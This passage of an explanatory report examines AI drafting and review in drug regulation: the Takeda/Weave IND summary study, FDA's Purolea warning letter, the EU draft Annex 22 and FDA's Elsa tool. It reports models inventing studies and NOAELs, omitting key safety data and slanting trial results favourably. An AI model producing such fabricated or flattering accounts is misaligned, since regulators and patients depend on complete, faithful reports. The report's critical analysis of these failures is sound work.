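A small study, *Translating evidence into practice* (2026), also suggests that people can miss more eligible patients than the Boston figures imply. An adapted version of the original TrialGPT found 9 of 11 eligible patients, while manual screening found 4. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) compared GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much smaller Mistral-7B with the judgement of two oncologists. All three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many patients current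 systems would miss.

Hospitals are adopting AI models for trial screening before better evidence is available. In January 2026, Mount Sinai in New York introduced a cancer-specific language model from Triomics across its whole health system, and it plans to study the effect on enrolment afterwards (Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai launches AI platform for clinical trial matching*). In August, the cancer research network SWOG announced a study of a tool that helps doctors find trials for their patients (SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026)). If these studies count only the patients who enrol, they will not show how many eligible patients the models rejected.

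## Drafting the summaries of a drug application

Omissions are also the main weakness of AI models that summarise study reports for drug companies. An IND, the application to begin testing a drug in people, includes summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. Writers condense dozens of reports, often more than 10,000 pages in all, into these summaries.

The drug company Takeda and the software company Weave tested how well a model can draft these summaries. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, report that Weave's tool produced first drafts in less than four hours instead of about 100, and that the drafts contained no critical errors. The tool was clearly fast, but the paper's detailed results contradict the claim about errors.

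### How Takeda and Weave tested the drafts

The team used two INDs that the FDA had already cleared and for which Takeda's writers had written the summaries by hand. IND-1, from June 2021, had 61 study reports totaling 18,870 pages. IND-2, from January 2024, had 58 reports totaling 11,425 pages.

Weave's tool, AutoIND, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. Software extracted the text from the reports, sorted it by section and inserted it into prompts that followed Takeda's style guide. The model then drafted three summaries for each IND, covering pharmacology (what the drug does in the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and removes it) and toxicology (what harm it does).

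Before the test, a regulatory writer and an AI engineer adjusted the prompts using five reports from each IND. They left those reports out of the quality assessment, but the remaining reports covered the same drugs, so the tool might do somewhat worse on a new drug.

One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts on correctness, completeness, consistency, redundancy, conciseness, clarity and emphasis. Each of these had several criteria, and each criterion earned 0 points (not present), 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (fully compliant). The score is a percentage:

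score = points awarded / maximum possible points

A draft that was merely acceptable on every criterion would therefore score 67%.

### Correct sentences in poor summaries

| Quality | IND-1 | IND-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Correctness, all three summaries | above 89% | above 89% |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Conciseness, pharmacokinetics | 30% | 66% |
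| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

On average the drafts were slightly better than acceptable, but the toxicology summaries were much worse. They scored 6.7% for emphasis, an average of 0.2 points out of 3. The model described laboratory procedures at length, down to the recipes for buffer solutions, and gave too little space to the results. Its text was three to five times as long as that of expert writers, yet 35% of the summaries left out essential parts of a study's design, such as the number of animals in each group.

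IND-2 did better than IND-1 on every measure in the table where the two differ. Its reports averaged 197 pages, compared with 309 for IND-1. Shorter reports may be easier to condense, but two applications are too few to tell.

The model made serious mistakes despite high scores for correctness. It gave an onset time of 11 hours instead of the 7 in the report, and reported an increase where the source showed a decrease. It wrote that an effect grew with the dose when the data showed no such pattern, and described adverse effects in studies that had found none. It also invented a *no observed adverse effect level* (NOAEL) for some in-vitro studies. A NOAEL is the highest dose at which the treated animals show no harmful effect, and companies use it to choose a safe first dose for people. In-vitro studies cannot produce a NOAEL because they use cells or tissue in a dish.

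Some omissions also made it impossible to judge the findings that the draft included. Without the control group's results, a reader cannot tell whether the drug caused a change in the treated animals. The model also used phrases like "at higher doses" instead of numbers, so a reader cannot tell which doses were harmful.

Eser and colleagues conclude from the overall scores that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but those scores are based on quality points rather than the share of text that is wrong. In the expert review, 60–70% of cases needed reordering and 70–80% needed cuts.

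### The claim of no critical errors

The team defined a critical regulatory error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Its two examples were attributing a NOAEL incorrectly and omitting the mandatory dose-formulation analysis. The model made both errors in its drafts, assigning NOAELs to in-vitro studies and always omitting the dose-formulation analysis.

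In a *dose-formulation analysis*, a laboratory tests the mixture given to the animals to confirm that it contained the intended amount of the drug. Suppose a report lists 100 mg per kilogram of body weight as the dose rats tolerated, but the mixture contained only half the intended amount. The rats tolerated 50 mg per kilogram, so if the company calculates the first human dose from the reported figure, volunteers will get twice as much as the evidence supports. If a summary omits the analysis, an FDA reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the laboratory tested the mixture.

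It would be more accurate to say that the drafts contained at least one kind of critical error throughout. The team had named the omission of the dose-formulation analysis as an example of a critical error, and it does not explain why the omission did not count. Elsewhere in the paper, the expert reviewers say that systematic omissions made the drafts "unsuitable for regulatory submission". In the claim's defence, an FDA reviewer would probably notice something as odd as a NOAEL for cells in a dish, and could still find the missing analysis in the full report. Takeda's experts also thought that no single error would necessarily have stopped the FDA from accepting the application.

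The study also cannot show whether the model did better or worse than a person. Takeda had human-written summaries of the same reports, and the assessor could have scored both versions without knowing which was which. People leave things out too, so the human-written versions might not have scored 100%. Takeda never submitted the AI drafts, so nobody knows how the FDA would have responded.

Takeda and Weave funded the study, and most of its authors worked for or held shares in one of the two companies. These ties are a good reason to distrust the favourable headline result, but they make the long list of faults more credible, because neither company stood to gain from exaggerating them.

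### How much time drafting tools save

The 100 hours for writing by hand is an estimate by Takeda's writers, who gave the same figure for both INDs although IND-1 had 65% more pages. More importantly, the 3.7 and 2.6 hours cover only the model's first draft. Nobody measured how long a person would need to cut the text to a third of its length, find the missing results and reorder the sections.

The vendor MadeAi has measured how much of the saving remains after review. *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues, compared AI summaries of 38 published studies with summaries by experts. The tool reduced human effort by 95.7% on the initial summary, but by only 47.8% including the time reviewers spent checking. If Takeda's summaries had the same overall saving, the work would take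 about 50 hours instead of 100.

Drug companies have published similar claims about *clinical study reports*, the full reports of individual trials that go into Module 5. By 2024, Pfizer was testing GPT-3.5 for part of this work, summarising safety tables (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024, *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports*). Merck (2025) says its own tool cut the average time for a first draft from 180 hours to 80 and halved the number of errors. The company submitted its first reports written with the tool in early 2025.

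Merck's time figure is more useful than Takeda's because it includes a full human review of the draft. The claim about errors is harder to interpret because Merck doesn't say how many reports it compared or who counted the errors. Merck also combines wrong data with typographical mistakes, and the categories it lists don't include omissions. McKinsey repeats both figures, but it helped build the tool, so this is not independent confirmation.

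An outside firm, Resaro, tested Merck's tool, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025). It tested only one report. Confidentiality rules and the software's design kept it from seeing the protocol and data tables that the model had used, so it reconstructed the source material from the finished report. If the model had left out a side effect, the reconstruction would have lacked it too, and the test could not have revealed the omission. A second model looked for errors, and people reviewed only the passages it flagged. The published account gives no error rates.

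Anthropic, which supplies Novo Nordisk's model, says on its website in *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* that the time to produce clinical study documents fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. A Novo Nordisk director quoted there says that writing time fell by 90%. A drop from ten weeks to ten minutes would be well over 99%, so the two figures must measure different things. The ten minutes presumably cover only the model's work, because people still review and approve the reports. Anthropic also says that review cycles are half as long as before and that regulators have given positive feedback, but it publishes no data on errors.

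The lowest estimate also comes from a company that sells a drafting tool, Yseop. Its vice-president for product, Timothy Martin, told Drug Discovery and Development that time savings on clinical study reports are typically around 30%, but can reach 50–70% for large documents. Since a vendor has little reason to understate its product's benefits, a company planning its schedule should probably expect to save between a third and a half of the time, and should measure its own savings only after the human review.

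### Why omissions and poor emphasis are hard to catch

A reviewer can catch a wrong number, such as "onset at 11 hours" where the source gives 7, by opening the cited page. Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing dose-formulation analysis or a dose skipped in an extracted table has no citation to check. Finding them would mean rereading 18,870 source pages, and nobody will do that to check a draft that took the model less than four hours.

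Poor emphasis is even harder to catch, because every sentence can be correct. Suppose a drug damaged the liver in three of ten monkeys at the highest dose. The model describes the animals' housing, feeding schedule and laboratory methods for two pages, then mentions the liver damage in the middle of a paragraph about blood tests. Companies often rely on *source tracing*, which means following each claim back to the record that supports it. Every claim here would pass, but an FDA reviewer in a hurry might miss the study's most important result.

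Having a second model check the draft helps much less with omissions than with other errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They made a flawed copy of each accurate note by removing, adding or changing a fact, then asked model reviewers, set up in eight ways, to score both versions. The reviewers scored the flawed copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or changed, but in only 50–63% when one had been removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

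*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler task, in which models reviewed lists of acceptable answers containing deliberate mistakes. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but only 10–15% of the missing ones. The largest model caught more of the missing entries, but mainly because it suggested many additions that did not belong on the list.

Fox and colleagues got better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing almost two-thirds of them, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in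 another. This could be a particular problem for drafts as repetitive as AutoIND's, where a result might appear in the conclusions but be missing from the section on that study.

People may not have the same trouble with omissions. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. But a regulatory writer can't read 61 reports in a few minutes and remember most of what they say, as a doctor can with the whole record of a consultation.

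### What newer models still leave out

The Takeda results no longer reflect what models can do, and newer models invent less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements across 75 answers. They still left out information that the experts included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different models also tended to omit the same things, so a company cannot rely on comparing two models' drafts to find what is missing.

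Other tests had worse results, even for invented claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a single annotator's scores for 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries, from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for unsupported claims was 1.55, because all three models regularly added statements that the annotator could not trace to the trial's record. The models also tended to present results somewhat too favourably, although the average for selective reporting was much better, at 2.71. This slant deserves attention in a drug application because the sponsor's staff have an interest in overlooking it.

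The MadeAi summaries scored 87.4% overall, but Viji Queen and colleagues found critical inaccuracies in 7.2% of the 180 sentences and critical omissions in 8.9%. About 16 sentences across the 38 summaries therefore had a critical omission, so as many as two in five summaries may have contained one. The problems mostly concerned patient subgroups, subtle safety findings and the interpretation of results, which are likely to interest an FDA reviewer most.

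The strongest models still produce uneven results when the output has to be complete. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), researchers had models convert clinical trial protocols into structured data. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the document in several steps, recovered 91.1% of the planned activities but only 20.3% of the "encounters" (events such as clinic visits). Claude Opus 5 recovered 87.2% of the activities and none of the encounters. A score of zero for such a capable model may partly reflect strict rules about answer format, but the gap would still be serious if a company used the output without noticing it.

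AI summaries of hospital stays often leave out important information. The tool in *OmitEHR* (2026) compares a summary with the patient's record and lists the ten most likely omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 25 summaries, and in 24 they agreed on at least one omission that mattered clinically. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both confirmed only 71, so even experts often disagree about what a summary needs to include. The test also does not measure how many omissions the tool failed to list.

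User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such checks, because a reader can easily prefer a well-written document without knowing what it leaves out. Users in *AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting* (2026) preferred AI-generated study documents to human-written ones in 93% of cases, but the sample was small.

None of these tests repeats Takeda's with a current model, and a consultation note or a research paper is much shorter than the reports behind an IND. A current model would probably avoid many of the wrong numbers and could follow instructions to write less. The evidence gives much less reason to expect it to include everything important and put the most important findings first.

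### How to review a drafted summary

The FDA's seven-step framework normally excludes drafting, so companies have to choose their own way to review drafts. To find omissions, the reviewer should start with the study reports and a list of what the summary must contain, because starting with the draft draws attention to what the model included.

For an animal safety study, the list might include the species, the number of animals per group, the doses, the dose-formulation results, the control group's results, the drug levels in the blood, the NOAEL and each harmful effect. Regulatory requirements and the study's protocol should determine the items, because a model that chose them might omit the same item from both the list and the draft. The model can then fill in the list, with a page number for every entry, and a person can check the entries. Any item the model misses will show up as an empty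 field. Such a list would have exposed the missing dose-formulation analysis in all of Takeda's drafts, and Eser and colleagues recommend mandatory fields.

This takes time, but less than writing by hand. With 15 items for each of 61 reports, a reviewer would have 915 entries to check, which would take about 30 hours at two minutes each. Together with the editing, this would use up much of the time the model saves, which again suggests a total saving closer to 50% than to 97%.

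A person should make the final decision about whether each requirement has been met. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet's evaluation of three research reports with a human evaluation based on the same checklist. The average completeness score was 96% in the model's evaluation and 82% in the human one. The model accepted weaker evidence that an item was present and often overlooked missing figure references and inaccurate figure descriptions.

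A second model can still be useful if it has to support its objections. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, one session of the model writes the draft and a new session audits it. The auditor must name each problem, propose a correction and cite the relevant pages with short quotations from the source, so a reviewer can check its objections quickly. But if the auditor reports no problems, the reviewer still knows little about what the draft omits.

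A form can't determine which findings a summary should emphasize. Before reading the model's draft, a toxicologist should write down the few findings that matter most for the first human dose and for the safety tests during the trial. She can then check whether the draft states them early, with the actual doses and numbers. If she reads the draft first, its emphasis may influence her own.

| Part of the work | What the model can do | Check |
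|---|---|---|
| Describing a study's design | Write the whole description | A person checks each required field against the cited page and looks up every empty one |
| Turning a table of results into text | Write the whole text | Software compares the numbers, and a person checks the direction of each change and looks for missing safety findings |
| Making names, units and order consistent | Make the changes | Software compares the old and new versions, and a person reads the differences |
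| Choosing which findings to stress | Suggest an order | A toxicologist compares it with a list she made beforehand |
| Judging what the findings mean for people | Collect the relevant passages | A toxicologist writes the conclusion, and a second expert reviews it against the study reports |

The NOAEL falls partly under the first kind of work and partly under the last. A model can copy it from a study report, and a person can check the copy in seconds. If the report doesn't give one, the model should leave the field empty. Someone with the right training then has to determine whether the study could have produced a NOAEL and, if so, what the animals' results show.

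## AI-written manufacturing records: the Purolea warning letter and the EU's Annex 22

Before a company makes a drug, it writes *specifications*, which list the tests that the ingredients and finished product must pass, and a *master production record*, which gives the instructions that staff follow for every batch. An error in a master production record can do more harm than one in a summary, because staff may repeat it in every batch. The binding rules on how companies make, test and document medicines are called *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), or CGMP in US texts.

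In April 2026 FDA warned Purolea, a small company that had let AI agents write manufacturing records and had not reviewed them. Nine months earlier, European regulators had published a draft, called Annex 22, that would keep language models out of the most important manufacturing tasks.

### What FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and published its findings in a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). A warning letter gives a company a chance to correct violations before the agency takes legal action, such as seizing its products.

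The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its specifications, procedures and master production records, and Purolea had not checked that these were accurate and met the rules. It had also sold drugs without *process validation*, or showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because the agent, in FDA's words, "never told you it was required".

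Most of the letter concerns problems with no clear connection to AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the loading door led directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for harmful microbes. It relied on its suppliers' certificates instead of testing ingredients properly, even though some ingredients were at high risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. FDA had not approved the shingles and herpes products, and US law does not exempt homeopathic drugs from approval.

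Purolea would therefore very likely have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI. The agents may have contributed to some of the other failures, for example by leaving a microbial test out of a procedure, but FDA did not describe the documents' contents or give an example of a mistake in them. Purolea's failure to review the documents would have broken the rule even if every document had been correct.

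The missing validation is the failure most closely tied to the AI. An agent asked for a production procedure can write a good one without mentioning that the company must also validate the process. Only someone who already knew the rules would notice the omission. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, thinks Purolea had no such person. "No one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong," she said in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026).

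Richardson does not think FDA objects to companies drafting documents with AI. She notes that the agency addressed only the tool's output, not its inputs. She guesses that Purolea used an ordinary commercial product, and advises manufacturers to use a closed system whose source material they know. A system that drew on FDA's own regulations might well have mentioned process validation, but someone would still have had to check its drafts.

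Earlier FDA letters had mentioned AI, but the Purolea letter seems to be the first in which FDA both gave the misuse of AI in drug manufacturing its own subsection and cited the failure to review AI-written documents as a violation of a specific GMP rule. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, the consultant Drapeau (2026) points out the separate subsection.

### The duty of the quality unit

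In this case, FDA relied on two sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations that are decades older than language models. The first, 21 CFR 211.22, requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit, which may be one person in a very small firm. Under paragraph (c), this unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The second, 21 CFR 211.100, requires written procedures for production and process control, which the quality unit must also review and approve. FDA cited this section for the missing process validation.

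Both sections apply regardless of who wrote the document. The violation would have been the same if a consultant or a new employee had written Purolea's specifications and the quality unit had not reviewed them. It is serious because US law treats a drug as adulterated if the company made it in breach of GMP, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the drug.

Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA sent the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, and asked how it would verify the quality of unexpired drugs already on the market.

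The consultant may help a company like Purolea more than the clearance rule. The owner of a small firm can authorise herself to clear documents, and her signature adds little if she does not know what the rules require. Drapeau notes that US regulations require staff to have suitable education, training and experience, but a company that has never heard of process validation may also be unaware of this requirement.

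### How much review is enough

Michael Davis, then acting head of FDA's drug centre, soon repeated the rule in stronger terms. In remarks quoted in National Law Review in May 2026, he said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear any AI output before the company acts on it, and that the agency would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation. FDA's letter had required only an "authorized" person, but an expert is closer to what Purolea lacked.

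The Epstein Becker Green lawyers who quoted Davis asked how much review this requires. A quality manager could say she had reviewed a specification whether she spent two days comparing it with the rules and laboratory data or skimmed it in ten minutes. The lawyers describe one possible standard, which would let staff review less if the company had shown that the tool was reliable, and they think this could encourage innovation. Without such a standard, quality staff have good reason to check everything, since FDA may hold them responsible for whatever they miss.

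How much this matters depends on what the tool produces. Suppose a quality manager spends two days reviewing a master production record that the factory then uses for 100 batches. That is less than half an hour per batch, which is little time to spend to avoid an error in all of them, so the company has little reason to cut back on this review, however reliable the tool is. But if a model sorts 5,000 customer complaints a year by urgency, reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 400 hours. The company could reasonably check only the complaints the model rates as urgent and a random sample of the rest, provided it has measured how often the model underrates a serious one.

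A literal reading of "any output" would also conflict with FDA's 2025 draft guidance, in which nobody clears the camera's result for each vial of Drug B. FDA presumably meant documents and advice in its letter to Purolea, since it gave procedures and specifications as examples. But it has not said so explicitly, and Davis's version is just as broad.

Epstein Becker Green suggests that FDA could settle part of the question in guidance, or assess AI tools for GMP work through a voluntary programme like the one that qualified AIM-NASH. Such a programme would suit a tool with one fixed task but would be harder to apply to a drafting tool, because the developer may replace the underlying model every few months and each company will give the tool different instructions.

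### What Annex 22 would allow

The EU's GMP guidelines have numbered annexes on particular subjects, such as computerised systems (Annex 11). Inspectors from EMA's working group on manufacturing drafted the new Annex 22 with PIC/S, an organisation of medicines inspectorates from many countries. They worked together to keep standards aligned worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Drapeau reports that FDA took part as an observer.

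The rules in the July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* depend first on whether an application is *critical*, meaning that it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In critical applications, manufacturers could use only models that are both *static* (they do not learn during use) and *deterministic* (they always give the same output for the same input). AIM-NASH would meet both conditions if it were a manufacturing tool. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them for other tasks if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose.

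Much of the draft is about testing. Before a test starts, an expert in the manufacturing process must set the results the model has to achieve, and these must be at least as good as those of the process it replaces. A company that wants to use a camera to look for underfilled vials would first have to find out how many its inspectors catch. Drapeau says most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

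Suppose the inspectors catch 90% of underfilled vials and the camera catches 93 of 100 underfilled vials in a test. The 95% confidence interval for the camera runs from about 86% to 97%, so it could be worse than the inspectors. The draft calls for enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number.

The test data must cover all common and rare variations, including relevant subgroups such as different factories, machines or types of defect. They must also be independent of the data used to build the model:

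- Developers must never have had access to the test data if the company set them aside from a larger pool before training.
- The company must restrict access, log every change, and keep no copies elsewhere.
- It must record when it used the data and how many times. A developer who tests 20 versions on the same vials and keeps the best one has partly fitted the model to the test.
- Physical objects used in training should not normally appear in the final test. If one photograph of a vial is in the training set and another is in the test, the model may simply recognise a scratch on the glass.
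- Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a small company cannot avoid this, they must work in a pair with a colleague who has not seen the data.

These rules are stricter and more specific than anything in FDA's draft guidance. After testing, the manufacturer must also control changes to the model and watch for inputs that differ from those used in testing. For models that sort or predict, the draft annex suggests returning "undecided" when confidence is very low, so that a person can take over.

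### Objections to excluding language models

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the main objections was that regulators should not categorically prohibit a technology. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the importance of the task and the controls around it. At a meeting with EMA in February 2026, industry associations asked that language models be allowed even in critical applications, under a strict risk-based framework. LifeFactFuture's *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from a life sciences consortium, argued for case-by-case evaluation and against blanket bans.

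The critics have a good point that consistent output isn't necessarily correct. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a language model can vary its wording but still always report the right dose. A company could also run a language model on its own computers, freeze it, and configure it to repeat its answers exactly. The draft would still exclude that model for being a language model, even though it would meet both of the draft's conditions.

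Repeatability still has some value, because if a model is fixed and consistent, a test passed today is good evidence about what it will do next month. Drapeau argues that language models weaken this evidence for several reasons besides their varying output. Users can't inspect the training data to see whether the test cases were in it. A model's explanation can be plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer, and its false answers can sound confident. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

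Some of these problems have solutions. The draft allows a company to collect test data after training has ended, so a manufacturer could test a language model on factory records created after the developer trained it. Running a frozen copy would prevent unannounced changes. Unreliable explanations and misplaced confidence have no equally simple remedy, and they matter more when a reviewer has to decide which outputs to examine closely.

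Commenters also asked for a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, discussed the request with O'Connell in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The request is reasonable because the European Commission says the annex emphasizes the quality of training data, yet the draft has two sections on test data and none on training data.

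Cuddy said the drafting group was considering whether to base the rules on a model's impact on quality and patients, and on how manufacturers can reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic. EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts whether *guardrails* (controls that block or flag bad outputs) can reliably catch invented data, and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

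EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows that industry or professional associations led all six topics in the public session. These associations know the factories best, but many of their members want permission to use these tools. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA had expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) shows that the inspectors still planned to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. The draft's exclusion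 of language models could change before then.

### Clearing the output or excluding the tool

In its letter to Purolea, FDA allows a company to use any AI tool to prepare GMP documents if a suitable person clears the output. The EU's draft Annex 22 would rule out some tools for some tasks, even if a careful reviewer checks the output.

| Use in a factory | FDA | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model drafts a drug's specification | Allowed if the quality unit reviews and clears it | Excluded if the task counts as critical |
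| A language model does non-critical GMP work | Allowed if the quality unit reviews and clears the output | Allowed if a qualified person takes responsibility for the output |
| A fixed image model checks vials | Allowed, with evidence that depends on model risk | Allowed after testing |
| A model that keeps learning controls a critical step | No general ban, but the company must manage changes to the model | Excluded |

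The first row shows how much depends on the meaning of "critical". A specification helps determine which batches reach patients, so it seems to affect product quality directly. But the quality unit must approve it before use, so a manufacturer could argue that the model's draft affects quality only indirectly. If regulators accepted this argument, the exclusion would hardly apply to documents. If they rejected it, a company could let an inexperienced employee write the first draft but not a language model, even though the same person would check either draft.

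FDA's approach is more flexible but relies heavily on the reviewer, and a company with no GMP knowledge can formally comply by signing everything. The European exclusion avoids this weakness, although a ban would not have stopped a company that was unaware of much older rules.

The European draft is clearer about how much review is enough, at least for the models it allows. If a person makes the final decision, a manufacturer may test the model less, but it must describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Staff may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model. This is close to the sliding scale that Epstein Becker Green described. European regulators could extend this approach to language models if they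 drop the exclusion, and FDA could adopt something similar.

Companies now mostly assume that their reviewers catch errors, and monitoring reviewers would require them to measure this. Drapeau suggests testing whether a reviewer can spot particular faults, such as an altered fact or an unsupported claim about the cause of a problem, under realistic time pressure. He would repeat the test whenever the person's role, the system, its version or the task changed. Drapeau advises companies on this kind of qualification, so he has an interest in recommending it. But a test with planted errors is cheap, and a factory would learn more from it than from a certificate from a course on AI.

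A good reviewer can miss an error that shows only across many outputs. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of *deviations*, events in which a factory departs from its procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had rated none of one packaging site's deviations high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile" that rarely came up in packaging. Some of the deviations it had rated medium or low should have been rated high.

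This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows a gap in a rule that relies on approving outputs one at a time. The company had done what FDA asked of Purolea and still underrated serious problems. The European draft would probably have exposed the fault before the site began using the tool, because it gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup to test separately. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

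## AI on the regulator's side: the FDA's Elsa

FDA staff had been using a language model called Elsa for ten months when the agency told Purolea to have a person clear everything the company's AI agents wrote. Elsa helps staff summarise safety reports, compare drug labels and search the files that companies submit. The FDA says its experts verify Elsa's output, but a company with a drug under review cannot see whether reviewers used Elsa or whether they verified what it produced.

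### From a chat tool to a search of the agency's files

The FDA launched Elsa for all employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors, on 2 June 2025, four weeks ahead of its own deadline. Tala Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a tool developed by the agency's drug centre. *AI At The FDA* (Chew, Hauke and Snyder, 2026) reports that the developers used Anthropic's model Claude.

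Elsa's first tasks included summarising adverse events (harm to patients, whether or not the drug caused it), comparing labels, writing database code, speeding up reviews of trial protocols and choosing factories to inspect. A reviewer can put two labels side by side and check every difference Elsa reports, but omissions from a summary of adverse events are as hard to spot as those in Takeda's drafts. According to the FDA, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily by December 2025. The agency then gave them AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, for work that included reviewing products before approval.

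Elsa uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, the method RECTIFIER used to pick passages from patients' notes for its model to read. Fakhouri says the FDA tailors Elsa's document collection to each centre. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but it can still miss the passage that matters.

At first, staff had to upload documents to each chat. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and announced HALO, a data platform that combines more than 40 separate systems for applications and submissions. It also began linking Elsa to HALO so that staff can ask about the files without uploading them. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," said Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to databases, and records what the model retrieved, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), a lawyer's account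 of a conference where FDA officials described their use of AI.

### Invented studies and the agency's reply

In July 2025, CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one of them said. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that Elsa also could not access many of the documents reviewers needed.

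Walsh acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other large language models (The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*). Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, replied that staff did not have to use Elsa. He said most used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. This is only partly reassuring, because an invented study does the most damage when staff are using Elsa to find studies.

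These accounts from six people show that the problem occurred, but not how often. A month earlier, Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, had found a similar split, with some employees calling Elsa accurate and others reporting wrong answers. The complaints are also old, newer models invent less, and HALO should give Elsa access to more of the documents it lacked. Misreporting a real study's result is more dangerous than inventing a study, because the reference exists and a reviewer has to read the paper to notice the error.

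The FDA now has an automated test, REN Bench, that compares language models' outputs with the agency's own data. Turow reports no scores from it, so outsiders still have little more than anecdotes about how accurate Elsa's summaries are.

At the conference, Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, described another problem that better retrieval would not solve. His programme uses AI to help assess toxicity from published papers. AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were well designed. If the 100 studies were small and poorly controlled and the three were large trials, a reviewer who relied on the count could reach the wrong conclusion even though the count was correct.

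### What 98% accuracy means for redaction

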